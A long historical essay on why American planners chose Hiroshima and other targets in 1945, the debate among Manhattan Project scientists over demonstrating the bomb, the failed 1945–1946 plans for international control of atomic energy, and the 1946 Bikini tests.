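The Target Committee wanted important targets in urban areas more than three miles across that American bombers were unlikely to attack before August. It gave its highest grade to Kyoto and Hiroshima. The minutes of May 12 list two psychological aims: to have the greatest possible effect on Japan, and to make the first use "sufficiently spectacular" for the world to recognize the weapon's importance. Kyoto was an intellectual center, and the members thought its people would be better able to understand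 the weapon's significance. Hiroshima was compact and had hills nearby that might focus the blast, so one bomb could destroy much of it. The members considered the Emperor's palace in Tokyo the most famous target but the least valuable strategically. They agreed not to recommend it and left any decision to bomb it to the authorities on military policy.

American bombers were burning down most of Japan's other large cities, so the planners had to keep them from bombing the cities chosen as atomic targets. Under a secret memorandum of May 17, the air forces in the Pacific were to leave Hiroshima, Kyoto and Niigata alone, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued formal orders on June 30. On June 6, Stimson told Truman he feared that the Air Force would leave Japan so thoroughly bombed that the new weapon would lack "a fair background to show its strength." In the same conversation, he said he did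 not want the United States to gain a reputation for outdoing Hitler in atrocities.

An undamaged city was also useful for measuring the bomb's effects. The Target Committee considered following the attack with a fire raid but preferred to wait a day, partly so that aircraft could photograph the damage done by the bomb alone. Keeping Hiroshima undamaged until the attack therefore had a technical purpose as well as a political one, although on June 6 Stimson was plainly talking about displaying the bomb's power.

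### Would a destroyed city help international control?

In June 1945, scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the Manhattan Project, considered how destroying a city would affect the chances of controlling the bomb afterwards. A committee led by James Franck sent Secretary of War Henry Stimson the Franck Report, which predicted that attacking Japanese cities would speed up a nuclear arms race by proving to every government that the bomb worked. Without that proof, it argued, other nations would join the race reluctantly and on guesswork. The committee also doubted that anyone would trust a country that had prepared such a weapon in secret, used it suddenly and then proposed to abolish it. It warned that the attack might horrify people around the world and divide Americans.

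Franck's committee proposed exploding the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States could then give Japan an ultimatum, and use the bomb only if the United Nations and the American public approved. The warning about an arms race is an argument for secrecy, not for this plan, because a successful demonstration would have shown other governments that the bomb worked, as an attack would. The point about trust is stronger, because it depends on what the United States did with the weapon and would hold even if every government knew that it worked.

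Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report on June 12 with a note in which he predicted the opposite. He wrote that without a "military demonstration," the war might last longer and kill more people, and it would be impossible to "impress the world with the need for national sacrifices" for lasting security. His argument comes very close to the strong claim about visible destruction, because it implies that nations would not give up anything important for their safety until they had seen the bomb used in war.

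Stimson's other scientific advisers, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, sided with Compton. On June 16 the four approved a short memorandum, whose text is in Exploring American Histories' *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945* (1945). Some colleagues, they wrote, wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken the United States in later negotiations. Others wanted to save American lives and thought that military use would also improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The four advisers leaned toward the second view and could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war." They added that they had no special competence in political or military problems.

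James Conant had come to a similar view. His granddaughter, Jennet Conant, writes in the biography *Man of the Hour* that his main argument for using the bomb in combat was the need to prove its "devastating strength" so that nations would see that war had become too destructive. In September 1944 he had linked international control to a demonstration that would kill nobody, but by May 31, 1945, he was suggesting a war plant surrounded by houses as the target. He changed his mind before the first test, so seeing an atomic explosion cannot have been the cause.

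Leo Szilard, a physicist at Chicago, organized a petition against the bombing. Edward Teller of Los Alamos declined to support it. He wrote to Szilard in July 1945 that the only hope was to let people know what the scientists had made, since this might convince them that another war would be fatal. He thought using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to convince them.

Szilard feared that an attack would start an arms race with Russia. In draft letters to the Secretary of War, now at the UC San Diego Library, he expected that within ten years other countries would have bombs that could each destroy ten to twenty square miles of a city. He saw no protection except controlling the making of bombs both inside and outside the United States. Yet he accepted that the government would want to demonstrate the bomb to the world sooner or later. He was unsure about the timing, because waiting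 might make an agreement with Russia easier to reach or might make Russia more suspicious.

The petition itself, dated July 3, left out these arguments and made a moral case. It asked Truman not to use the bomb at that stage of the war, at least until the United States had announced its terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. By the Army's count, 64 Chicago scientists signed.

In a poll that July, taken at Compton's request, more than 150 scientists at the laboratory chose among five options, from all-out use to keeping the bomb secret. About two thirds voted for a preliminary demonstration, and the rest were divided between all-out use and no use at all. But some of the two thirds wanted the demonstration to be an attack on a military target, so the poll does not show that most of the laboratory wanted a demonstration without casualties.

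### The case that the bombing was staged

Byun and Carson argue that American leaders staged the bombing to change how the world saw American power. They build on Lee Ann Fujii, a political scientist who studied why people in civil wars and lynch mobs put violence on display. They expect such a display to tempt a government when it fears that a rival is stronger just as the powers are about to settle a new international order, and when it doubts that outsiders will understand its new weapon. American leaders had both worries in 1945. They expected the Soviet army to dominate Europe, and Stimson wrote that only the "first actual war trial" could show for certain what the bomb would do.

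They take each option that officials discussed and examine the reasons officials gave at the time for choosing or rejecting it. They then ask whether those officials would have chosen differently if they had not expected the bomb to change perceptions of power. Their best evidence is the Target Committee's wish for international recognition of the bomb, Stimson's remark about a fair background, and the orders protecting Hiroshima.

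Parsons's memorandum of May 1944, about ruining as many buildings as possible, can support more than one reading. Byun and Carson cite it as an early sign of interest in visible destruction. Malloy cites it to show that the bomb's design had already made a city the likely target. He thinks psychological effect mattered only later, when planners had to choose which city. His account better explains why planners gave up on fleets and naval bases as targets, while Byun and Carson's better explains why they wanted a city not yet bombed.

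Byun and Carson also overstate what the scientific advisers wrote on June 16. The four physicists wanted the first use to improve international relations, but they said they rejected a demonstration because none seemed likely to end the war. They also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and inviting suggestions for cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to surprise the whole world.

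### Limiting revulsion

A display of power can make the country behind it look cruel, and American officials tried to prevent this. Stimson removed Kyoto, the Target Committee's first choice, from the target list and replaced it with Kokura, which had a large arsenal. He argued that destroying a city so dear to the Japanese might leave them too bitter to reconcile with the United States after the war and push them toward the Russians. According to his diary for July 24, Truman strongly agreed.

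After the bombings, officials tried to control how the public understood them. Truman publicly called Hiroshima a military base on August 9. The same day, an official in the Office of War Information, the government's propaganda agency, said in a memorandum that all public statements should present the targets as military. General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces hoped to publish photographs with the aiming point marked in the center of the city. He thought showing the bomb's accuracy might answer the charge of indiscriminate bombing.

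Pictures of the flattened cities circulated widely after Japan surrendered, but officials censored or played down the effects of radiation on survivors' bodies. Byun and Carson draw here on the journalist Lesley Blume's *Fallout* (2020). Americans who saw Hiroshima in the newspapers therefore saw mostly ruined buildings. Pictures of radiation injuries might have made them more afraid of atomic war or angrier at their own government, and either reaction could have affected support for international control.

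### Japan, the Soviet Union or the whole world

Historians usually argue about the bombing's main purpose. Traditionalists, as Byun and Carson call them, hold that Truman wanted to end the war quickly and gave little thought to Moscow. The Army's history sets out the military case. Allied planners expected to invade Kyushu in November 1945 and Honshu, the main island, five months later, and Japanese troops had inflicted heavy casualties even in hopeless positions. Only two bombs would be ready by August, so each had to have a quick effect. But some American admirals believed that blockade and bombing could defeat Japan without an invasion.

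The rival revisionist school holds that the bombings were meant mainly to impress the Soviet Union. The British physicist P.M.S. Blackett proposed this in 1948, and the historian Gar Alperovitz developed it in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965). Szilard recalled that Byrnes told him in May 1945 that possessing and demonstrating the bomb would make Russia "more manageable in Europe." Truman said on his way to meet Stalin in July that a successful test would give him a hammer to use on both the Russians and the Japanese. Barton Bernstein, who takes a middle position, thinks that ending the war was the primary aim and that the prospect of Soviet concessions was a bonus that discouraged anyone from reconsidering the bomb's use.

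Byun and Carson accept that the bombing was meant to influence both Japan and the Soviet Union, and they add the rest of the world as an audience. Much of the evidence is consistent with all of these views, because the same ruined city would shock Tokyo, impress Moscow and show everyone else what the bomb could do. The Target Committee's minutes are the most helpful evidence, since the members listed international recognition separately from the effect on Japan. The members may have been thinking mainly of Moscow, but Byun and Carson reply that American officials freely named the Soviet Union in secret papers when they meant it. Bernstein's order of priorities still fits the record best, although some planners had other foreign governments in mind besides the Soviet one.

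### Reasons given before and after the bombing

The people who chose the targets later had to defend their choice, so it matters when they gave their reasons. Compton's note, the advisers' memorandum and Teller's letter, all from June or July 1945, show that some did hope beforehand that using the bomb would lead to peace or international control. As early as January 1944, Bohr had argued that the bomb was so terrible it might force countries to change their relations once everyone understood its power. After the July test, Bush and James Conant told the Interim Committee that avoiding an arms race "must be the prime objective of every sane man." This shows how much they wanted control, but not that they thought destroying a city was necessary to achieve it. Jennet Conant's account of her grandfather's reasoning was written later, so Compton's dated note is firmer evidence.

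The best-known defense of using the bomb on cities came in February 1947, when Stimson argued in *Harper's Magazine* that nothing would have hurt the war effort more than a warning or demonstration followed by a dud. According to Malloy, McGeorge Bundy assembled the article from drafts by several insiders. Byun and Carson note that the advisers' memorandum of June 1945 does not mention duds. Officials had already planned for a possible dud at Truk in 1943, but Stimson probably gave the worry more weight in 1947 than it had carried in 1945.

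Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the two overriding considerations had been saving lives in the war and the effect on "our strength and the stability of the postwar world." The Army's history quotes the same testimony without the words "our strength," which makes his motive sound more peaceful than he had claimed.

Bush, James Conant, Compton and Franck all took the danger seriously before anyone had seen an atomic explosion. But they understood the physics and had years to think about it, so their example doesn't show how quickly an outsider would have believed them. Compton thought outsiders would need to see the bomb used in war, while Franck's committee thought using it that way would make outsiders harder to win over. After the bombings, governments seriously discussed international control, and the Soviet Union sped up its bomb program. Nobody can say whether a harmless demonstration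 would have brought more control, less of an arms race, or neither, because the United States never tried one.

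## Plans for international control after Hiroshima, 1945–1946

The world learned that the atomic bomb existed at almost the same moment it saw what the bomb could do to a city. Until August 6, 1945, only people who knew the secret could propose controlling it, so some of the plans that followed would have appeared after any announcement of the bomb, even one that harmed nobody. To judge the effect of the destruction, it is fairer to compare what the same insiders thought before and after the bombing.

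### Proposals from 1944

Niels Bohr met Prime Minister Winston Churchill in May 1944 and President Roosevelt in August. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating over control. In a memorandum that July, he called for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security." Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the memorandum did not explain how anyone would verify compliance or what would happen to existing plants and weapons. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but the meeting mainly led the president to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr's contacts with Soviet citizens brought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes."

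Vannevar Bush and James Conant wrote to Stimson in September 1944. They expected that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years and that the United States could not monopolize the raw materials. They warned that too much secrecy might start an arms race with the Soviet Union. They wanted to publish the science, keep only military and manufacturing details secret, and let an international organization carry out inspections.

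Forecasts of harm led these men to propose control, but did not persuade a head of government to accept it. This is only weak evidence that leaders needed to see Hiroshima first. Roosevelt died in April 1945, so nobody knows how he would have reacted, and Churchill did not change his mind after the bombing. Churchill, who left office in July 1945, thought the bomb could keep the Soviet Union in check and let Britain and the United States dominate world affairs for some time. By the time Washington took up international control, different people were in charge.

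### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

In November 1945 Bush gave Byrnes a more detailed plan, to be carried out in stages. A United Nations agency would first spread scientific information. Inspections would follow, while governments gradually revealed their raw materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. State Department officials revised the plan so that the stages could overlap. Byrnes took it to Moscow in December, where Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created the commission in January 1946.

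Byrnes then asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to work out an American proposal. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Most of the consultants knew little about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught them and then wrote much of the text. They finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (U.S. Department of State, 1946) in March.

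The consultants did not think inspection alone could work. If states could legally mine uranium and make bomb material for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with it. The plan therefore gave the dangerous work to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the uranium and thorium mines, the refineries and the plants that produced fissionable material. Any state that owned such a mine or plant would then be in violation, whatever it intended. States would need a license from the authority even for safe activities (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

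The authority would also run its own reactors and supply fuel to national power stations. It would first "denature" the fuel by adding another isotope, which was supposed to make it useless in a bomb. It would research both atomic weapons and peaceful uses of atomic energy. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes the report's requirement that the authority be "in the very forefront of technical competence," because an agency that only policed other people's work might not recognize a new danger.

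The authority would spread its plants among several countries to keep what the report called a strategic balance, so that no government should gain a decisive lead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil. The United States would hand over its information, materials and plants in stages, and its bombs last. It could keep making bombs until the authority existed, and the report gave no date for stopping. The report also did not specify whether the United Nations would destroy the American bombs or keep them. Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants were deliberately vague, because some supporters wanted the bombs destroyed and others wanted the United Nations to use them against aggressors. Supporters of an international air force had split in much the same way over bombers in the 1930s.

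Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. The report admitted that a state with complex installations and considerable skill could remove the added isotope. Other scientists and General Groves criticized the idea soon after the report came out, and it never proved workable. The plan also depended on uranium being scarce, but by the 1950s prospectors had found far more than experts had expected. Even if every government had signed, the authority might have lost control of the material within a decade.

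### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to represent the United States on the new commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for a plan others had written. He presented his own version on June 14 and told the delegates they had to choose between "the quick and the dead," according to the LessWrong post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

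Baruch kept the proposed international authority but reduced what it would own, allowing private companies to mine and refine uranium under its supervision. He also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to bar the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect violators.

The order of the steps in Baruch's plan was probably more important. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would reveal nothing comparable at that stage. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn what it wanted and then withdraw, losing little. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same objection at the time. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the state of its research and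 the size of its ore deposits, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

Most of the public argument was about the veto, which may have been the least important issue. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch had misjudged the veto. If a state broke the treaty and began making bombs, the others could respond as they chose, even by going to war, and a Security Council veto would not stop them. Baruch insisted that only a state planning to cheat would want a veto. He had also told Americans so often how important the issue was that he could hardly give way on it.

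The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan on June 19. States would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Making or using such a weapon would be a crime against humanity, but each state would set the penalties in its own law. Two committees under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply, would organize the exchange of information and oversee compliance. The United States would have had to disarm before it could be confident that nobody else was building a bomb. Historians generally believe that Moscow expected a refusal and made the offer for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American program.

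The two sides moved slightly closer in the autumn, when the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that the veto need not apply to the daily work of inspectors. On December 30 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Australia had suggested that the two opponents might abstain and list the passages they disliked. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but Kihss (1946), reporting from Lake Success, New York, for the *New York Herald Tribune*, and the cable *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs* both describe a meeting of the commission.

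The ten votes put nothing into force because the commission could only report to the Security Council. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, the Council sent the matter back in March 1947, the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949.

### Why a radical plan found support

Zaidi and Dafoe attribute support for the plan to fear of atomic weapons, the recent war, the opportunities postwar rebuilding offered under American influence, and the scientists' campaign.

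The war and the rebuilding had already helped to produce the United Nations Charter in June 1945, which was milder than the later plans for atomic energy. Nobody in the 1940s made comparably radical plans for other weapons. American incendiary bombs had killed something like 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night that March, yet no government proposed that an international body own the factories that made such bombs. The recent war explains why politicians would listen to a drastic plan, but neither the war nor the number of dead explains why they wanted one only for atomic energy.

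Hiroshima made it easy to believe that any future major war would be atomic, and people feared a war far more destructive than anything they had seen. At the end of 1946 the United States had only about seven bombs and no other country had any. But people imagined several countries with large arsenals, partly because scientists had built the first bomb so quickly and partly because novels and magazine articles described what might come next. In the 1930s, British planners had similarly extrapolated from a few earlier raids on London to a million deaths. The visible destruction at Hiroshima was the starting point for the forecasts of 1946, but most of the danger that international control was meant to prevent was still only predicted.

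The scientists' influence depended on the bomb, because their prestige came from having built it. About thirty of them went to Washington between October and December 1945 to lobby, and others gave interviews and radio talks. The detailed plan would not have existed without Oppenheimer. But the scientists spent much of 1946 fighting over whether civilians or the army should run atomic energy inside the United States. This left them less time to examine the international plan, whose reliance on denaturing needed more scrutiny than it got.

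Atomic energy also looked unusually easy to control, a factor Zaidi and Dafoe do not list among their conditions. Experts thought uranium was rare, and making bomb material took enormous plants. Plans to abolish bombers had run into the problem that states could convert airliners into bombers. Denaturing seemed to solve the same problem for atomic power by letting states keep the useful part of the technology without the dangerous part. Politicians may have accepted the plan partly because it looked workable. A plan to control an equally frightening danger might have attracted less support if the danger had looked harder to control.

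### How individual officials changed their minds

Stimson's changes of mind give the best support for the claim that seeing destruction matters, though they are hard to interpret. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to give Moscow no atomic information without a "real quid pro quo," such as freer government inside the Soviet Union. By June 1945 he would also consider a settlement over Eastern Europe or an agreement on international control in exchange. After the July test he became more demanding and wanted the Soviet Union to liberalize before any cooperation began. In September, a month after the bombings, he dropped that condition. He proposed that the Soviet Union stop its atomic work and that, in return, the West share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb.

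Stimson's policy changed in opposite directions after the desert test and after the destruction of the cities. He already thought the bomb extraordinary before Hiroshima. At the end of May he told the Interim Committee that it meant "a new relationship of man to the universe" (quoted in *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*). Zaidi and Dafoe think he grew more worried about the bomb's dangers and realized that Moscow would never accept his terms. They also suspect that retirement made it easier for him to recommend an idealistic policy, since he would not bear the political risk. Chace (1996) adds in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* that Stimson had a small heart attack a few days after Hiroshima. Any of these factors could have changed his advice that September.

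Byrnes moved toward international control in December 1945 for diplomatic reasons, and office politics kept him supporting it a little longer. He set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. He had left several powerful and skeptical members of Congress out of his earlier planning, and they worked against him. By the middle of 1946 he thought cooperation with the Soviet Union was impossible.

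Truman committed the United States to the principle of international control in the autumn of 1945, under domestic pressure and before Byrnes had asked Moscow for anything in return. He was interested enough to let Acheson's committee work, but lost interest by mid-1946, once he decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Nothing suggests that he had come to think the bomb was less destructive.

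Groves knew as much about the bomb's effects as anyone in government, but that knowledge did not lead him to advocate the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. He told a public hearing in late 1945 that an atomic war would cause "only" 40 million American casualties. In January 1946 he advised Congress that the country needed either a strictly enforceable world agreement or supremacy for itself and its allies. If atomic weapons were to exist, he wrote, the United States had to have "the best, the biggest and the most." He doubted that anyone could enforce a world agreement, so in practice he favored supremacy.

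There is little evidence that Baruch's views on international control really changed. Historians mostly regard him as a weak supporter from the start, who thought his plan was the most the United States could safely offer and preferred no agreement to a more generous one. He gave up soon after the talks stalled.

Oppenheimer had endorsed the use of the bomb in June 1945, but that autumn he told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him at a distance. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer was urging Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. He still feared an arms race, but no longer expected the Soviet Union to agree to anything that would prevent one.

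These men disagreed about the Soviet Union much more than about whether the bomb could destroy cities. Truman and Oppenheimer gave up on international control when they lost confidence in Moscow. If the sight of Hiroshima had been enough to sustain their support, that support should have lasted longer than a year or two.

### Attlee and Stalin

Clement Attlee became British prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima. In a memorandum of August 28, 1945, he told a few ministers that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had to start building a new world order together at once. In the same memorandum, he wrote that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. In November he signed a joint declaration with Truman and the Canadian prime minister that, according to Wu, laid the foundation for the United Nations commission.

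Attlee and a small group of ministers secretly approved a British bomb in January 1947, a little over a week after the vote at Lake Success. The stalemate there was part of the reason, but an American law of August 1946 had also cut Britain off from most atomic information, despite a wartime agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill to cooperate. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British program, thought the decision was almost instinctive. Ministers felt that a great power had to have the weapon and that Britain needed it to deter an enemy who might get one. Attlee could have still believed everything he wrote in August 1945 and made this choice, once he could not count on a world authority or American help.

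Stalin had known about the Manhattan Project from spies well before August 1945, and Truman had told him in July that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. The Soviet program was still fairly small. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), argues that Stalin did not take the weapon seriously until Hiroshima showed what it could do. On August 20 Stalin put the program under a special committee led by Lavrenti Beria, his secret police chief, and gave it priority for money and labor. According to a second-hand account, Stalin told the program's leaders that Hiroshima had shaken the world and destroyed the balance of power, and that he wanted a bomb as soon as possible.

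Stalin fits one part of the claim very well, because the use of the bomb in war moved him more than years of secret reports had. But he responded by trying to get a bomb of his own. Zaidi and Dafoe find no sign that he feared the weapon's effects or an arms race, and they describe him as fully committed to the Soviet bomb after August 1945.

The Franck Report had predicted that attacking cities would speed up an arms race, and the timing of Stalin's order fits that prediction. It is harder to tell whether a harmless demonstration would have led to a different decision. Stalin reportedly complained about the balance of power, and he would also have learned from a successful explosion on an empty island that the United States had a weapon he lacked. The American government helped him on August 12 by publishing the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. Groves had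 approved the report, believing it would be of little use to Moscow, but the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The ruined cities may have made Stalin hurry, but he had strong reasons to want the bomb however the Americans revealed it.

The destruction also led people to conclusions other than international control or simply possessing the bomb. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that Japan's experience would have "a restraining or cautioning influence" on Soviet leaders (quoted in Byun and Carson). If he was right, the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki would help keep the peace, and there was less need for an international authority.

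Others were so afraid of a future atomic war that they wanted to threaten or start a smaller one first. Between 1945 and 1949, several American generals and commentators wanted to use force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had pacifist sympathies, called for threatening war as part of a plan for world peace. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. But the public was weary after the last war and did not want another major one. That weariness had helped the case for international control, and it also helped prevent a war to impose it. The United States also had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and too little intelligence to choose targets well.

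### Why the talks failed

News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada and the United States broke in February 1946, possibly through a leak from Groves. Public and official support for international control fell sharply, and Truman stopped backing civilian control of atomic energy at home. But the effort continued, with Acheson's committee finishing its report in March and Baruch presenting his plan in June. The scandal probably made a tougher American plan more likely by increasing the influence of people who already distrusted Moscow. Historians disagree about how much the spying affected broader American policy toward the Soviet Union.

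Soviet conduct did more lasting damage. Moscow missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran in March 1946, and its pressure on Turkey alarmed Washington later that year. George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, had argued in his "Long Telegram" of February that Soviet policy was expansionist by nature. Truman and Byrnes both took a harder line toward Moscow over these months. Soviet officials also had grounds to distrust Washington. A Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko expected that any controlling body would in practice be American. Inspectors could also have located Soviet plants as targets for the attack that some Americans were openly recommending.

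American officials were in no hurry because most of them expected the United States to be the only country with atomic bombs for a long time. From November 1945, Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one. He based this partly on an effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and because that effort was secret, few people could challenge him. Bush, James Conant and Szilard correctly expected a much shorter monopoly, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing their case freely. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. A correct forecast might have made international control seem more urgent, but it might also have strengthened calls for a preventive attack.

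By mid-1946 American and Soviet officials were both negotiating largely for propaganda. This insincerity explains the behavior of Baruch and Gromyko better than that of Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer, who by every indication believed their plan could work. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that blaming Soviet refusal was "a most essential part of a true answer" but that Americans still had to ask why they had not done better. According to Summerscales, he thought Washington should have approached Soviet leaders directly at the highest level, and he regarded Baruch's plan as a bargaining position that could never have been the basis for an agreement.

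Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plans to fail. They put most weight on obstacles that better diplomacy could not have removed. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack and, in Stalin's eyes, threatened his rule. Any sequence of steps would also have left one side vulnerable for a time, because only one of them had the bomb. Baruch wanted the Americans to disarm last, which would have let them stop halfway with their bombs intact. Gromyko wanted them to disarm first, but they would then have lost their advantage before they knew what the Soviet Union was building. Forty years later, Gromyko said that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

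On this view, the failure is weak evidence of how much Hiroshima had changed Americans' views, since Stalin could have blocked an agreement even if every official in Washington had wanted one. But Zaidi and Dafoe may underestimate the chance of success. They say it would have required radically different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, after which his successors might have been more accommodating. Stalin was then 66, an age at which death is not a remote possibility. They also acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one, so their judgment about what Moscow would have accepted is less certain than their other judgments.

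Writers who regret the lost chance have not really answered them. Chace, writing 25 years earlier, thought that the Cold War might never have happened if Acheson had succeeded, but this leaves open how likely success was. In the blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei argues that a few small changes to history could have avoided much of the danger, but also suspects that a single authority with a monopoly may be far less feasible than a narrower enforcement agency.

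The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 offers a partial check on the theory that American officials neglected international control because they were overconfident that their monopoly would last. If that were the only reason, the end of the monopoly should have revived their interest. Instead, the talks were suspended within three months, and the United States went on to develop the hydrogen bomb. By then the Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin and the United States had formed an alliance against it, so Washington had less reason to trust an agreement than in 1946.

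## The Bikini tests of 1946 and 1954 and the test ban of 1963

On July 1, 1946, about two weeks after Bernard Baruch presented his plan to the United Nations, an American bomber dropped an atomic bomb on a fleet of empty warships at Bikini, a coral atoll in the Marshall Islands. This test and another that month made up Operation Crossroads. Foreign observers could watch an atomic explosion that was meant to kill nobody, much as James Franck's committee had wanted in 1945. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at the same atoll, and radioactive ash fell on people far outside the area that officials had cleared. Bravo caused much more lasting alarm than Crossroads, even though the government had publicized Crossroads around the world and tried to keep Bravo secret.

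### The audience at Bikini

Crossroads began with a dispute between the American services. Air Force leaders thought that air power was making navies obsolete and wanted to sink captured Japanese ships with atomic bombs. The Navy agreed to tests because it hoped to show that warships could survive. The operation involved more than 90 target ships and about 42,000 personnel, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2016). Each of the eleven other countries on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, including the Soviet Union, sent two observers. In *Operation Crossroads*, Mitchel (1946), a press officer at the first test, counted more than 160 correspondents there. They could write whatever they saw, but officials reviewed all photographs.

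Critics thought the timing was terrible. Senator Scott Lucas called the tests a "grandiose display of atomic power," and the radio commentator Raymond Gram Swing said the Navy was preparing for the failure of the talks on control. James Conant, by contrast, told a meeting at the Council on Foreign Relations that the Russians were more likely to accept an effective agreement if the United States stayed strong and kept making bombs. Truman postponed the first test from May to July. The National Security Archive attributes the delay to the conflict with the UN talks, while the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads* attributes it to a wish to let members of Congress attend, though only thirteen came to the first test.

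The Navy also needed an empty atoll. In February 1946 the military governor, Commodore Ben Wyatt, told the 167 people of Bikini that they had to leave so that the United States could run tests "for the good of mankind." Wyatt reported that they were proud to help, but one of them later said they felt they had no choice. They expected to return. The Navy took them to Rongerik, where food and water ran short, and then to other islands. Officials began moving people back to Bikini in the late 1960s. They had badly underestimated how much contaminated coconut the returning islanders would eat, and had to remove them again in 1978.

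### "Not so much"

Popular predictions before the first test were wild. *Breath-Holding Before a Blast* (1946) reported that one man feared the bomb would destroy gravity and another expected it to turn the oceans into gas. The French scientist Robert Esnault-Pelterie warned of a fatal chain reaction. In Casablanca, according to Time, thousands of people mistook the noise of wine casks falling off a truck for the Last Judgment, and riots followed.

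The Federation of American Scientists, a new group that included many Los Alamos scientists, expected much less. It said the bomb might sink only one or two ships and warned that the number sunk would be a poor measure of the bomb's power. Oppenheimer told Truman that the tests dealt with a "trivial" problem, because atomic weapons were overwhelmingly effective against cities.

The bomb missed its aiming point by at least 1,500 feet. It sank five ships and damaged about 40 others. Most reporters watched from at least 18 miles away, could barely feel the explosion, and did not see the worst damage until the next day. Time reported that Simon Alexandrov, one of the two Soviet observers, pointed at the cloud, shrugged and said "Not so much." Many reporters took the same view in their first stories. Mitchel complained that these stories had turned the bomb from a terrifying myth into a practical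 joke, like an exploding cigar. About a third of the American journalists left before the second test.

William Parsons, now a rear admiral and one of the officers in charge of the tests, had said in 1944 that a desert demonstration would be a "fizzle." The reaction at Bikini was much as he had predicted, but it does not settle the 1945 argument over demonstrating the bomb. The bomb had missed its target, the observers were too far away, and newspapers had led people to expect something close to the end of the world. Everyone also knew about Hiroshima, so their reaction cannot show how a harmless explosion would have affected people who had never heard of the bomb. It does show that a demonstration can make a weapon seem weaker if people expected more.

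The Soviet observers sent home reports of "general disappointment" with the first explosion. Alexandrov told an American scientist, Paul Galtsoff, that the purpose of the tests was "to frighten the Soviets" but that they were "not afraid." Galtsoff suspected he was bluffing. On the observers' ship, the Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan, saying it left the United States too powerful. When Americans replied that they had promised to destroy their bombs, the Soviets said they did not believe it. *Pravda* acknowledged the bomb's enormous destructive power but claimed that the test had undermined faith in American talk of atomic disarmament. Moscow had other reasons to reject the plan, so the tests may have done little more than give it a good argument for doing so.

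The invitation also helped the Soviet bomb program in a small way. When Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949, Lavrenti Beria reportedly called Mikhail Meshcheryakov, the other Soviet observer from Bikini, to ask whether the explosion had looked like the American one.

### Radiation and the Evaluation Board

In the second test, on July 25, a bomb exploded 90 feet under water. It threw up a column of about a million tons of water and sank nine ships, including a battleship and an aircraft carrier. Radioactive spray covered many of the other ships. Sailors tried to scrub the decks clean, and some officers found it hard to believe that a spotless deck could be dangerous. Stafford Warren, the task force's radiation safety adviser, persuaded its commander, Admiral William Blandy, to halt the work on August 10. By then, many men had worked on contaminated ships.

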